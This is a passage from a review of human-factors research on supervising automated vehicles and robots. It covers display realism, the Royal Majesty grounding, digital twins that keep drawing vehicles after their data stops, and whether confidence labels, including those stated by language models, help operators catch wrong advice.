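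*Naïve Realism* (Smallman and Cook, 2011) later compared people's display preferences with how well they performed when laying and judging hidden routes across terrain. Participants generally expected to need more realism than they did. A less detailed display made the overall shape of the terrain clearer, which was what they needed to lay a well-hidden route. People with high spatial ability corrected their expectations by doing the task, while others needed explicit feedback on their performance. A company that chooses a display based on operators' preferences may therefore buy the wrong one. The same risk applies to live three-dimensional models of a site.

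In the 2001 drone experiment, more realistic terrain made participants rely more on highlighting cues when the cues were reliable. Yet *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. A trust questionnaire might therefore not reveal that a new, more realistic display has changed what operators check.

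Remote ship centres are now investing in realistic displays. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, which its designers tested with the small autonomous ferry milliAmpere1. Over seven design rounds, it grew from a single screen in a van into a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and vibration. The article reports substantially better situation awareness and lower mental load, but gives no figures and does not say how the team measured awareness. A wide view and sound can restore cues that an operator on shore lacks. The designers also aim to make operators feel connected to the vessel, which is a separate goal, and the research on realism suggests testing it with probe questions as well as asking operators for their opinions.

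### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A display can be convincing without being lifelike. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 1997 that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about an hour after departure. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which calculates the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It cannot detect wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

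The autopilot steered by the positions the receiver kept sending, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned route. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket without injuries, roughly 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

On average, the error grew by only half a mile an hour, so the plotted position never jumped. The receiver signaled the change with a chirp of about a second and small letters on its screen, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for solution. In SEEV's terms, the letters had little salience, the officers did not expect the GPS to fail, and looking took effort because the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge.

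The ship had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, that would have revealed the error, but the officers did not regularly compare its position with the GPS position. The bridge system compared the GPS position with one it calculated itself. Because both positions were now calculated from the same compass and speed log, they drifted together and no alarm sounded. Such a comparison can reveal this kind of error only if the two positions come from different sensors.

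Radar did not reveal the mistake to the chief officer either. He mistook the echo of another buoy for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, which he expected at about that position. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system, their inadequate training, and shortcomings in the system's design and the procedures for using it. A single accident cannot show how often crews make such errors, but this one shows that trained officers can make them over many hours and several changes of watch.

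### Watching several vehicles at once

The Royal Majesty's officers had one ship to watch. An operator with several vehicles also has to decide which one to look at, and each stays unwatched while the operator deals with another. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage:

number of robots = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on it each time. If a robot runs for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one operator can manage NT/IT + 1 = 600/30 + 1 = 21 robots.

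Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell pointed out that robots also wait for help, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need it. They added these waits to the interaction time. If a robot waits 10 seconds while the operator is busy and 20 seconds for the operator to notice it, the estimate drops to 600/60 + 1 = 11 robots. A display that halved the time robots wait unnoticed would raise it to 13. These figures are averages, so the operator can still fall badly behind when several robots need help at once.

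Research on ships suggests that switching between vessels is a problem in itself. In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (2026), Man and Persson list frequent switching among the main challenges for future shore centres, along with fatigue from monitoring many screens, floods of alarms and the loss of bodily cues. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares found that the unsafe operator actions identified for autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. In both situations, an operator may have to act on a vessel they were not watching a moment earlier.

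What a vehicle is doing also affects whether the operator looks at it. Zhou and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 novices who watched recordings of two indoor robots for eight minutes, with three camera views of each. Given how much time the robots spent on each activity, participants shifted their gaze to a robot more often than expected when it was handling objects or carrying out a purposeful action, and less often than expected when it was driving or standing still. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something.

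This matters for supervisors of delivery robots because a robot stuck in the road is standing still, so they may look at it least when it most needs help. The evidence is only suggestive, because the participants had no decisions to make, the researchers had told them to talk to the robots to stay engaged, and the study did not measure situation awareness.

Zhou and colleagues hope that designers will eventually adapt robots' behaviour to each operator's "attention profile", a record of what tends to draw that person's gaze. Their data give this limited support. Participants who watched the same setting, such as the kitchen, agreed fairly well on which actions drew their eyes, with a coefficient of agreement between 0.54 and 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement), but across all settings the coefficient was 0.24. What people looked at may therefore have depended more on the scene than on stable personal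 habits, although each participant also saw a different pair of clips. A timer that changes colour when any robot has stood still for unusually long would make a stuck robot easier to notice without needing a personal profile.

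## Does a digital twin improve an operator's grasp of the real system?

A digital twin is a model of a physical system that is updated with live data. An operator who supervises robots through one sees a drawing of the street and the robots, either beside the camera feeds or in place of them. The drawing can show the scene from any angle and needs much less data than video, but it can show a robot where there is none.

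### Model, shadow or twin?

Engineers distinguish three kinds of digital representation by how they exchange data with the real system. A digital model, or simulation, has no automatic link to it. A digital shadow receives live data from the system but sends nothing back. A digital twin in the strict sense also acts on the system, so closing a valve on the screen closes the real one. Camara Dit Pinto, Villeneuve and colleagues use this distinction in *Reality anchor methodology* (2024) and note that most systems now in development are closer to digital shadows.

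Everyday usage of the term "digital twin" is looser. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results*, 86% of respondents had set up a digital twin for themselves or helped clients do so. The survey was aimed at people already interested in twins, and the institute warns that the lack of a shared definition may have inflated the figure. An operator's knowledge of the real system depends mostly on incoming data, which shadows and strict twins receive but simulations lack.

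### How the software produces the picture

Measurements are noisy and arrive late, so the software does not simply draw the latest one. It repeats three steps, often many times a second:

1. Predict: from the last estimate and a model of how the robot moves, work out where it should be now.
2. Correct: when a measurement arrives, move the estimate part of the way towards it.
3. Draw the result.

The correction usually has this form:

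new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

If the model predicts that the robot is at 100 m, GPS measures it at 104 m, and K, the weight given to the measurement, is 0.25, the software draws the robot at 101 m. A low K keeps the drawn robot from jumping about, but the picture takes longer to change when the prediction is wrong.

When no measurement arrives, the software skips the correction step and carries on with the other two, so the drawn robot keeps moving along the street. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty worked in much the same way after it lost its signal. A twin without data can therefore look exactly like one that is working, whereas video freezes when its data stops. Many twin programs also calculate how uncertain the estimate is, and this uncertainty grows with every missed correction, but the operator doesn't know this unless the display shows it.

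### Half a second late, then no data at all

Suppose a robotaxi travels at 10 m/s and its data take half a second to reach the control centre. A display that draws each position as it arrives shows the car 5 m behind its true position. A predictive display moves the car forward to make up for the delay, and the simplest kind assumes the car's speed stays constant. If the car is braking at 4 m/s², the prediction is off by only ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 m, as long as data keep arriving.

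Predictive displays can help a great deal. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites an experiment with 57 participants in which a simple predictive display brought a 20% improvement. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) reports a computer simulation with a half-second delay. In it, a prediction that assumed constant speed kept the vehicle on the same path it would have taken with no delay, and a more elaborate method did no better.

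Suppose the link fails just as the car starts to brake. The car stops after 10/4 = 2.5 s, having covered 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m, but the twin still has it moving at 10 m/s.

| Time since the link failed | True distance travelled | Distance on the screen | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| 2.5 s | 12.5 m | 25 m | 12.5 m |
| 5 s | 12.5 m | 50 m | 37.5 m |

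If there is a crossing 12 m ahead, the screen shows the car past it while the real car is stopped on it. If engineers have programmed the car to brake whenever it loses contact, the constant-speed assumption will be wrong every time the link fails. A better model would include the braking rule, but it would still miss whatever its designers left out. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) gives slippery roads and crosswinds as examples of disturbances that make predictions worse.

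After 2.5 seconds, an honest screen would show:

- The last confirmed position, with a marker at 0 m and the speed the car had there.
- The age of the data, which is 2.5 s. The software should count from when the car took the measurement. Counting from when the message arrived would give 2 s.
- An uncertainty region covering everywhere the car could be. If it can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it has travelled between about 6 and 31 m.

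The predicted car at 25 m could stay on the screen as an outline, so that operators don't mistake it for a sighting. If the car's top speed is 15 m/s, the region where the car might be would reach about 144 m after ten seconds, and the operator would see that the map no longer shows where the car is. Experiments on confidence labels address more directly whether operators make good use of displayed uncertainty.

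### Twin and video on a poor connection

*QoE Benchmarking of Resilient 6G Teleoperation* (Šabanović, Schippers and colleagues, 2026) compared a digital twin with video at TU Dortmund University. Twenty-five people, mostly students, played two-minute games of air hockey against a robot arm. They wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled a second arm by moving a hand. The headset showed either video from a camera above the table or the twin, which was a drawing of the table, puck and paddles. Everyone played with both displays on a good connection and on a poor one, which lost about 1% of the data on average, in bursts of 20–25%.

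| | Twin, good connection | Twin, poor connection | Video, good connection | Video, poor connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals scored per goal conceded | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of the game with the puck at rest | 8.0% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 34.0% |
| Average rating by players (out of 7) | 5.18 | 4.51 | 5.00 | 2.71 |

On the poor connection, the goal ratio was about 58% higher with the twin, though the paper reports an advantage of "up to 70%". Small losses badly degrade compressed video because each frame builds on earlier ones, so one lost packet can spoil several. The twin needs only the next set of positions. It also used 0.9 megabits a second, compared with 12 for the video.

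On the good connection, the twin's advantage probably arose instead because the real robot arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the puck, while the puck drawn in the twin was always visible.

The task also suited a twin unusually well. The puck was an image on a large screen between the two arms, so the game software had its exact position, and nothing could appear on the table that was missing from the twin. On a street, a twin shows a cyclist only after sensors and software have detected them, whereas degraded video might still show a moving smear. Šabanović and colleagues warn, though they did not test this, that a twin's steady picture can hide network faults, so operators may not notice at once that they are losing control, especially when unexpected objects are present.

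Other comparisons have the same limitation. In *RoboTwin* (2025), people who traced spirals with a remote robot arm moved more precisely and reported less workload with a twin than with video, even with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but the spirals stayed still and no other objects entered the scene. *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026), a study of remote handling, acknowledges that what its twin shows depends on how accurately the software reconstructs the scene and keeps the robot and the objects aligned and synchronised. *Digital Twin-Driven VR Teleoperation with Multi-View Spatial Perception for Surgical Robots* (2026) nevertheless describes a research platform that replaces the video entirely with a rendered scene, in which a surgeon can see only what the model contains.

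### The lunar rover: better training or better supervision?

The most striking figures for digital twins come from a mock lunar mission in *Practice Makes Perfect* (O'Keefe, McCutchan and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four people recruited on a university campus operated a small rover with a robotic arm from another room. They had 15 minutes to drive it to a group of radio antennas, find the misaligned one, grip it and turn it to the right position. They viewed the rover's stereo camera feed through a virtual-reality headset and steered with a games controller.

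All participants could try the controls for ten minutes. Half then did the task once with the real rover. The other half did it once with a virtual copy of the rover and room, and then with the real rover.

The group that had practised finished the real task 28% faster (p = 0.006) and made 85% fewer unrecoverable errors (p = 0.014), in which they tipped an antenna off its base. These errors did not end the mission, because the experimenters stopped the clock and set the antenna upright, and everyone finished in time. The group that had practised also reported 36% less time pressure and 17% less frustration, but only 4% less mental demand.

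The experiment tested the twin only for training, so it provides no evidence about supervising a live system through one. Both groups watched live video while they drove the real rover, and neither could consult the twin. Strictly speaking, the virtual copy was a simulation, because the team had matched its movements to the rover's beforehand and used no live data in the practice run. The experiment also added no artificial delay, although a real link to the Moon would have one.

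The study by O'Keefe and colleagues is promising but incomplete evidence about training. They say its largest limitation is that the comparison group had no practice run at all. An hour with a crude simulator, or one run with the real rover, might have helped as much. The abstract also reports increased situation awareness, but the questionnaires covered workload, usability and mood, and the results include no measure of awareness.

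A virtual copy that works well for training might make a poor live display. The team found that the real rover took about 7.6 seconds to turn full circle, while the virtual one took about 6.5. People learned the task despite this difference, but if a live display used the same model without corrections, the drawn rover would complete its circle when the real one still had about 55 degrees to go.

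### Twins for control rooms

Camara Dit Pinto and colleagues started by identifying what they call "reality anchors", the elements of a situation that people need in order to understand it and make decisions. To find them for gas leaks on an offshore oil and gas vessel, they studied the company's written procedures and then interviewed operators about what they do in practice. Practice differed from the procedures. In the control room, operators have less than ten minutes to react, and they write their report at the end instead of along the way.

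The resulting list had about thirty anchors, including the type and position of each gas sensor, the wind, and permits that show where people are working. The researchers built most of them into a prototype and tested it with five operators, each with more than 15 years' experience. Every operator worked through five leaks of varying severity. A researcher controlled the simulated plant behind the scenes, and still pictures replaced the security camera feeds.

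When operators described what had happened, they used only what was on the list, which suggests that the interviews had found the important information. They relied most on the alarms and rarely opened maintenance or weather details, so a designer could remove some of them to reduce clutter. The test does not show that the prototype improved awareness, because there was no other display to compare it with and the operators rated their own awareness using SART. Choosing SART was reasonable at the design stage, because SAGAT requires a list of what operators need to know and the team was still trying to establish that list.

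Two of the scenarios came close to testing how operators deal with doubtful data. In one, a single sensor raised an alarm that no other source confirmed. In the other, an intermittent alarm could have meant either a faulty sensor or a very small leak. The results show which information operators used, but not how often they judged these alarms correctly.

Čustović, Cao and colleagues (2025) drew on 16 interviews in *Enhancing Situation Awareness of Construction Managers using Human-centered Digital Twins*. They found that managers of off-site production need to move from an overview down to details, while managers of on-site assembly go back and forth between the two quickly.

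*Multimodal immersive digital twin platform for cyber–physical robot fleets in nuclear environments* (Baniqued, Bremner and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface the researchers built for three ground robots and a drone that inspect nuclear sites. Six robotics experts from the British company Sellafield Ltd. and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency each tried it for about 40 minutes with an entirely virtual fleet. The researchers sorted their comments on its usability into 37 positive and 65 negative points. The overhead mini-map and the three-dimensional map did best, with 15 positive points and no negative ones. Four of the six experts wanted to see all the camera feeds side by side, so they did not regard the rendered scene as a full substitute for video.

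The study did not measure situation awareness, but it found a serious problem. Most of the experts did not at first understand the small circle beside each robot's name, which was green when the robot was connected and grey when it was not. The circle distinguished a live robot from a drawing of its last position. One expert suggested using a Wi-Fi symbol instead. Showing the age of the data in seconds would be clearer still, because a connected robot can also send old data.

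The map in this system was often a few seconds old even when everything worked, because the software redrew its blocks about every 2.8 seconds on average. Baniqued and colleagues consider this acceptable for mapping a building, since the map isn't meant to follow fast-moving objects. A person walking at 1.5 m/s would cover about 4 m between updates.

### Would operators notice that the twin was wrong?

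People seem inclined to trust digital twins. *Trust me, I'm a twin* (2025), a Bath study by the Centre for People-Led Digitalisation, found that participants from the automotive, aerospace and marine engineering sectors reported high trust in twins even for uses that are not currently feasible. Some may have been imagining a more capable twin than any that exists. The centre recommends that organisations explain what a particular twin can do and how its developers validated it. Someone who trusts twins in general has little reason to check how old a particular twin's information is, and the common preference for realistic displays could make this worse.

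Operators can also lose trust in these systems. Pollick, Bailey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position Paper* that users of AI often rely on it too much at first, then lose trust quickly when it underperforms, and that the same could happen with twins. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a study in which operators often saw that a model's predictions did not match the actual condition of batteries, and trusted it less as a result. Without a count of the errors these operators missed, the study is only weak evidence of how reliably people catch errors.

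Very few experiments appear to have tested whether operators notice when a digital twin is wrong, and none of the twin studies described here deliberately introduced an error and measured how many people noticed it. This is a large gap, because a twin that is always right is almost certain to help. The experiment would not be hard to run. Operators could supervise ten simulated vehicles, one of which would stop while its twin on the screen kept moving. Researchers would time how long each operator took to notice, with and without the data's age shown on the screen, and with and without a camera feed. Research on missed alerts suggests that many operators would take a long time, but that prediction is based on other kinds of automation.

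### Letting software look for the mismatch

Software can check a twin continuously by comparing its predictions with incoming measurements. A single difference means little, because measurements are noisy. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, therefore adds the differences up:

new total = old total + size of the difference − allowance (never below zero)

If the allowance is 1 m and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5 m, a steady difference of 2 m adds 1 m at each check and sets off the alarm at the sixth, even though no single difference would have looked alarming. *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* (2020) used a CUSUM test in a simulation to detect when an attacker was feeding a drone false GPS positions.

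A twin's accuracy is harder to check when it predicts something that depends partly on luck. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023), in *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins*, consider a fire service that uses a twin to decide where to move spare engines during a major incident. Slow response times afterwards might mean that the twin is wrong, or just that fires broke out in awkward places. Their method runs the twin thousands of times for each decision and notes where the real result falls among the simulated ones. If the twin is accurate, the real results should be spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in the worst tenth of the simulations. If they cluster at one end, the twin no longer matches the real system.

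In Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's simulated city, new traffic signals delayed some engines by up to four minutes, which the twin did not account for. Their method detected the problem within 40 decisions in 92 of 100 runs. That may be fast enough for planners, but 40 major incidents could take years to occur. In a separate test, the twin's predictions were slightly biased, and the best-performing version of the method had detected the bias in only about a quarter of runs after 100 decisions. Detection is also slower when the twin starts out accurate and drifts later. They intend the method for checks between decisions, so it would not warn an operator in the middle of an incident.

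All these methods need fresh, independent measurements, which the position check on the Royal Majesty lacked. When the robotaxi's link fails, no new measurements arrive for comparison, so a CUSUM total stays where it was. A display can still show how long ago the last message left the car, which the software can calculate without any statistics.

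## Do confidence labels help operators catch wrong advice?

Software can also estimate how likely each of its recommendations is to be right. A confidence label shows this estimate beside the advice, as a number ("go, 90%"), a word ("go, highly confident") or a colour.

If the crossing advice described earlier had a confidence label that showed a lower rating whenever snow made the advice less reliable, the operator would know when to check the camera feed more carefully.

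### What makes a label informative?

Confidence labels are calibrated if they match how often the recommendations are right over many cases, so that 90% of the recommendations labelled "90%" turn out to be right. To measure this, researchers often group recommendations into bands by stated confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of recommendations in each band, and a perfect score is zero.

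A calibrated confidence label may not help operators catch wrong advice. If an aid is right 75% of the time and labels every recommendation "75%", the labels are perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell which quarter of the advice to reject. Labels also need to be higher for right advice than for wrong advice, a property called discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of right advice has a higher label than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the labels do no better than chance at separating right advice from wrong, and 1 means they separate the two completely.

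Engineers can improve a model's calibration without improving its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a language model, GPT-4.1, as it picked puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The model gave its choices an average probability of 97% but picked the right piece only 53% of the time. A standard rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, but AUROC, a measure of discrimination, went from 0.64 to 0.62.

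### Numbers, words and colours

Numbers can look more precise than the estimates behind them, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns. Words avoid that problem, but people disagree about how probable "likely" is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared language models' interpretations of such words with norms from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people did but rated them as more probable, and "possible" varied most. If models use these words the same way when they write, operators will underestimate the probability that a model expresses as "likely".

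People also disagree about what the label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An operator who read a label that way would not check the advice, although doing so is still the operator's job.

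Ingram, Moreton and colleagues compared ways of displaying confidence in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021). Their 74 participants, mostly students, decided whether to keep the names that software gave to 160 pictures. Half the names were wrong. The software's confidence appeared as a red, yellow or green label, as a percentage, as a bar graph, or not at all. Participants kept between 45% and 47% of the names in all four conditions. But half the participants liked the bar graph best, and only 7% preferred no confidence display.

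Picture quality mattered far more. Participants kept 7% of the wrong names when the picture was clear and 31% when it was cropped and blurred. Someone who can see that the picture shows a dog doesn't much need the software's confidence level to reject the name "cat".

### Two hundred drone assignments

Operators usually face harder judgements than naming a clear picture. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 undergraduates a laboratory task with 200 missions. Students had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The importance of each factor changed between missions, and route conditions such as rain could alter the figures.

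A decision aid recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or done both. After every mission, students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

The experiment varied two features of the display. One was transparency, or how much of the aid's reasoning the student could see. With low transparency, the display showed only the weight the aid gave each factor. With high transparency, graphs also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and the scores it had calculated. If the aid had left out the rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Every student completed 100 missions with each version.

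The other feature was a confidence label, which 67 of the students saw and 64 did not. It described the aid as either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the researchers explained meant 90% and 60%. The labels were perfectly calibrated. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones. That gives an AUROC of 0.70.

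| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| Students with labels | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 |
| – on "somewhat confident" advice | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| – on "highly confident" advice | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |
| All students, low transparency | 86% | 72% | 1.81 | −0.25 |
| All students, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.15 | −0.39 |

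Confidence labels had no net benefit. Overall, they did not significantly change students' accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. But students rejected more advice, both wrong and right, when the label showed low confidence. When it showed high confidence, they accepted more of both and decided nearly two seconds faster. The labels changed how inclined students were to agree (c) but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong (d′).

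High transparency did raise d′. Students accepted more of the right advice, decided about a second faster and reported less workload. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though the graphs showed the aid's mistakes. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected a low-confidence label to prompt students to check the graphs, so that the two features would work better together than separately, but they found no evidence of this.

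### When can a label raise accuracy?

Arithmetic explains much of this result. Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions between two options with an aid that labels half of its recommendations 90% confident and the other half 60%, and that these labels are accurate.

| What the operator does | Right decisions on 50 cases labelled 90% | Right decisions on 50 cases labelled 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
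| Accepts all advice | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Refuses all advice labelled 60% | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Ignores the advice and works out every case, with 80% accuracy | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Works out only the cases labelled 60%, with 80% accuracy | 45 | 40 | 85 |

An operator who rejects low-confidence advice makes ten fewer correct decisions than one who follows it, because advice with a 60% label is still more likely to be right than wrong. The label helps only if the operator responds to it by checking the advice with a method that is right more than 60% of the time. That operator also does half as much checking as one who works out every case.

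The students had little to gain from the labels because most were already checking the aid's advice. In unaided practice they had chosen the right vehicle 82–84% of the time, which was better than the aid. If they had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation and worked out the rest alone at 83%, they would have been right about 86–87% of the time. Students without labels were already right about 84% of the time, and those with labels about 85%. On "highly confident" advice, students with labels were right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted all of it.

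Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a robot company would not. Suppose that wrongly following a "go" costs C and that needlessly refusing one costs W. If p is the chance that the advice is right, accepting costs (1 − p)C on average and refusing costs pW. Accepting is then the better choice only when:

p > C / (C + W)

If a wrong "go" does ten times as much harm as a needless wait, an operator who cannot check the advice should follow "go" only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, likely to be right. That operator should refuse "go" advice labelled 90% but follow "wait" advice with the same label. A single green badge for "highly confident" does not show this difference.

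### Pilots and ice

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found that pilots handled icing better when a decision aid showed its confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, more often reversed a first response that wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

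Professional skill may have contributed, but the labels were also very different. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots reported that they disagreed with all low-confidence advice. In a choice between two options, rejecting advice that is right 25% of the time gives the correct answer 75% of the time. Doing the same with the students' 60% labels would give the correct answer only 40% of the time.

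If an aid chooses between only two options and its designers know that its choice is wrong three times out of four, they can program it to recommend the other one. Better software could therefore provide some of the benefit of a low-confidence label without the label. When there are many options, advice that is right 25% of the time may be the best available, and an operator who rejects it still has to find the answer.

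### Graded alarms and busy operators

Alarms can also carry confidence labels. A graded or "likelihood" alarm might show "OK", "potentially too high" or "too high", while an ordinary one shows only "OK" or "too high". In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found that people did better with graded alarms. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk later compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with an ordinary alarm in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Extra stages may add little if operators respond to neighbouring stages in the same way.

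Grading alarms by confidence could help operators choose which ones to check. The tip-over detector described earlier raised 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose that 80 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones came from strong sensor readings, and that the display showed these in red and the rest in amber. Red alarms would be true 44% of the time and amber ones 2%. An operator with time for only 180 checks could check every red alarm and find 80 of the 99 tipped robots, compared with about 16 if they chose 180 alarms at random.

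In two studies by Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley, participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid. They used the aid no better when it gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage than when it gave only a verdict.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that workload explains the difference. In the alarm studies, people also had a second task to do by hand, so they could not check everything and had to choose what to check. In the dot and drone tasks, people could examine every case. If this explanation is correct, labels should be more useful to someone supervising twenty robots than single-task laboratory results imply. Adding a second, manual task to the drone experiment would test this directly.

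### When people and software find the same cases hard

In the drone experiment, the researchers assigned confidence labels at random within the set of right recommendations and within the set of wrong ones, so a low label did not mark a harder mission. Real software tends to report the lowest confidence when the picture is dark or the data are sparse, and people find those cases hard too.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people online to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, which is clearer than "confidence: 80%". They chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should, but their final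 accuracy did not improve. They were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so replacing even its least confident predictions with their own would not have helped on average.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) says that people should ideally follow whichever is more confident, themselves or the AI, but that both are often miscalibrated. Results on whether people come close to this ideal are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reported that showing confidence levels made people's reliance on the AI more appropriate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

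### Labels that are wrong

The labels in the studies discussed so far were mostly accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of inaccurate labels in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

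When the confidence labels were accurate, the AI's help raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points when the labels were too high, because participants followed more wrong advice, and 6.5 points when the labels were too low, because they rejected more right advice. Only 26% of participants noticed when the labels were too high, and only 29% noticed when they were too low.

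In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during training. About three quarters of participants then recognised it. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its right advice, so their results were no better overall. People who are warned that labels run ten points high apparently find it hard to just subtract ten points.

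Under favourable conditions, people can learn from experience to correct for misleading confidence labels. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right. The AI's confidence was the only useful clue, and participants saw the correct answer after each judgement. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end. For one group, the researchers reversed the labels so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never learned to use them.

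The labels in this experiment were unusually informative. Someone who used them perfectly could have judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time. Participants also received immediate feedback, which is rare outside the laboratory. An operator who rejects a "go" and lets the robot wait seldom finds out whether the road was clear, and so learns little about how reliable the label is.

### Confidence from language models

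Software agents built on language models can state their confidence in any answer, but the figure may not vary enough to be useful. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was correct about 82% of the time, while Fable 5's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. On questions with buried evidence, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90% or more, and about 22 of them were wrong. Of the five answers with a confidence between 60% and 89%, four were wrong. An operator who checked only the answers below 90% would have caught four errors and missed about 22.

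*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated. The best performer in its comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. On very hard problems, stated confidence can still help rank answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Across the 87 it then attempted, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as the labels in the drone experiment.

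Words tend to carry less information than numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how models put risks into words and found that GPT-5.4 and the others used a narrow range of moderate terms, however uncertain the figures were. This may partly be sensible restraint, but an operator who reads "moderate risk" on every alert cannot use the label to decide which alert to open first. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) distinguishes two losses between a model's internal confidence and a reader's impression of it, one in calibration and one in discrimination.

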